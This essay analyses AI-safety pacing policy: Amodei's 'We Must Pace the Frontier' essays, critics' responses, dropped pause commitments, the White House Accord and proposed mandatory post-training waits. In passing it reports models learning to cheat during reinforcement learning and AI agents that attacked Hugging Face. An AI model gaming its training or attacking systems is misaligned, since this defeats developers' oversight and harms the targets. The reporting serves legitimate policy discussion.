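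The August study had important limits. The failures were narrower than those in commercial models, and some failures are too rare or too new for any test to detect. Claude's methods may have damaged abilities that nobody checked. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious omission because the cheating arose in that kind of training.

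If AI systems working as researchers increased the total stock of safety research tenfold, risk would fall by about 16%, based on the career calculator's guess of 5% per doubling. But the same systems also speed up capability research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, UNN reports. In Carlsmith's terms, safety research would need a similar boost just to avoid falling further behind capability research.

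Developers also need time to check the results. Anthropic's trouble in the spring arose because the company could create training tasks faster than people could review them. AI could likewise produce safety methods faster than people can test them. More automated research would then make slower development more valuable, because people would need the time to find out which methods work.

### How much slower?

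Amodei used to see little point in slowing down because he thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that this has changed, because AI systems now help build their successors and a more capable group of agents with the same aims as those that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment.

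His September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Some of its leaders had already signed the AI company employees' open letter, which called for more coordination on the pace of development.

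In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he expects good practices to spread without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could help spread practices that employees notice and admire, but it seems less likely to work for a safeguard that would delay a rival by several months.

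thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence in order to set this example, and so encourages others to race as well. He also considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. If he is right, competitors could copy Anthropic perfectly and still be in great danger.

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan allows far too little time. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian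 states might build advanced AI first.

They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, as Greenblatt and MIRI do, but the pauses of 2026 were much shorter than either view calls for. Amodei wants a year or two, and OpenAI's two training pauses together lasted less than a month.

### Promises and rules

Companies can also withdraw voluntary commitments. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's current policy relies more on public safety goals, which it sets out in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

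Anthropic later paused some of its work several times in 2026, so losing the promise didn't make it careless. But a promise matters most when keeping it would hurt the company, and none of these pauses required Anthropic to fall far behind.

The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Auditors could still help by finding where a company has failed to apply its own safeguards.

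After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, which gives some idea of how much further a binding rule could go. UNN attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure, which is what Gan's model would predict for a laboratory acting alone.

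A 14-day wait has a small effect. If AI help doubles the speed of progress and the company lost all of that help while it waited, it would work at half speed and lose seven days of progress. In practice it would lose less, because it could keep using older models. On the same assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set the company back at most 30 to 45 days per model, and every competitor would lose the same amount.

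Amodei's other proposals would make it harder to ignore a safety finding. Government agencies or licensed organisations would have to test models, and evaluators inside the companies could check what developers were really doing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the law would also block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved enough. A bad test result could then stop even a reckless company.

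Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objects that the plan depends on officials nobody has made trustworthy. He also thinks established companies would write the rules to keep competitors out. The danger from untrustworthy officials is real, particularly if one agency could stop any project. The concern about established companies is a reason to involve other people in drafting the law, but it doesn't show that the rules would be easy on Anthropic, which would have to wait at least four times as long as it does now.

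On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Agreement between two leading companies could make a law easier to pass. But Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that state governments have led AI regulation in the United States so far, and Washington is still debating whether federal law should override state rules. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A weak federal law that overrode stricter state rules would leave more decisions about safety to each company.
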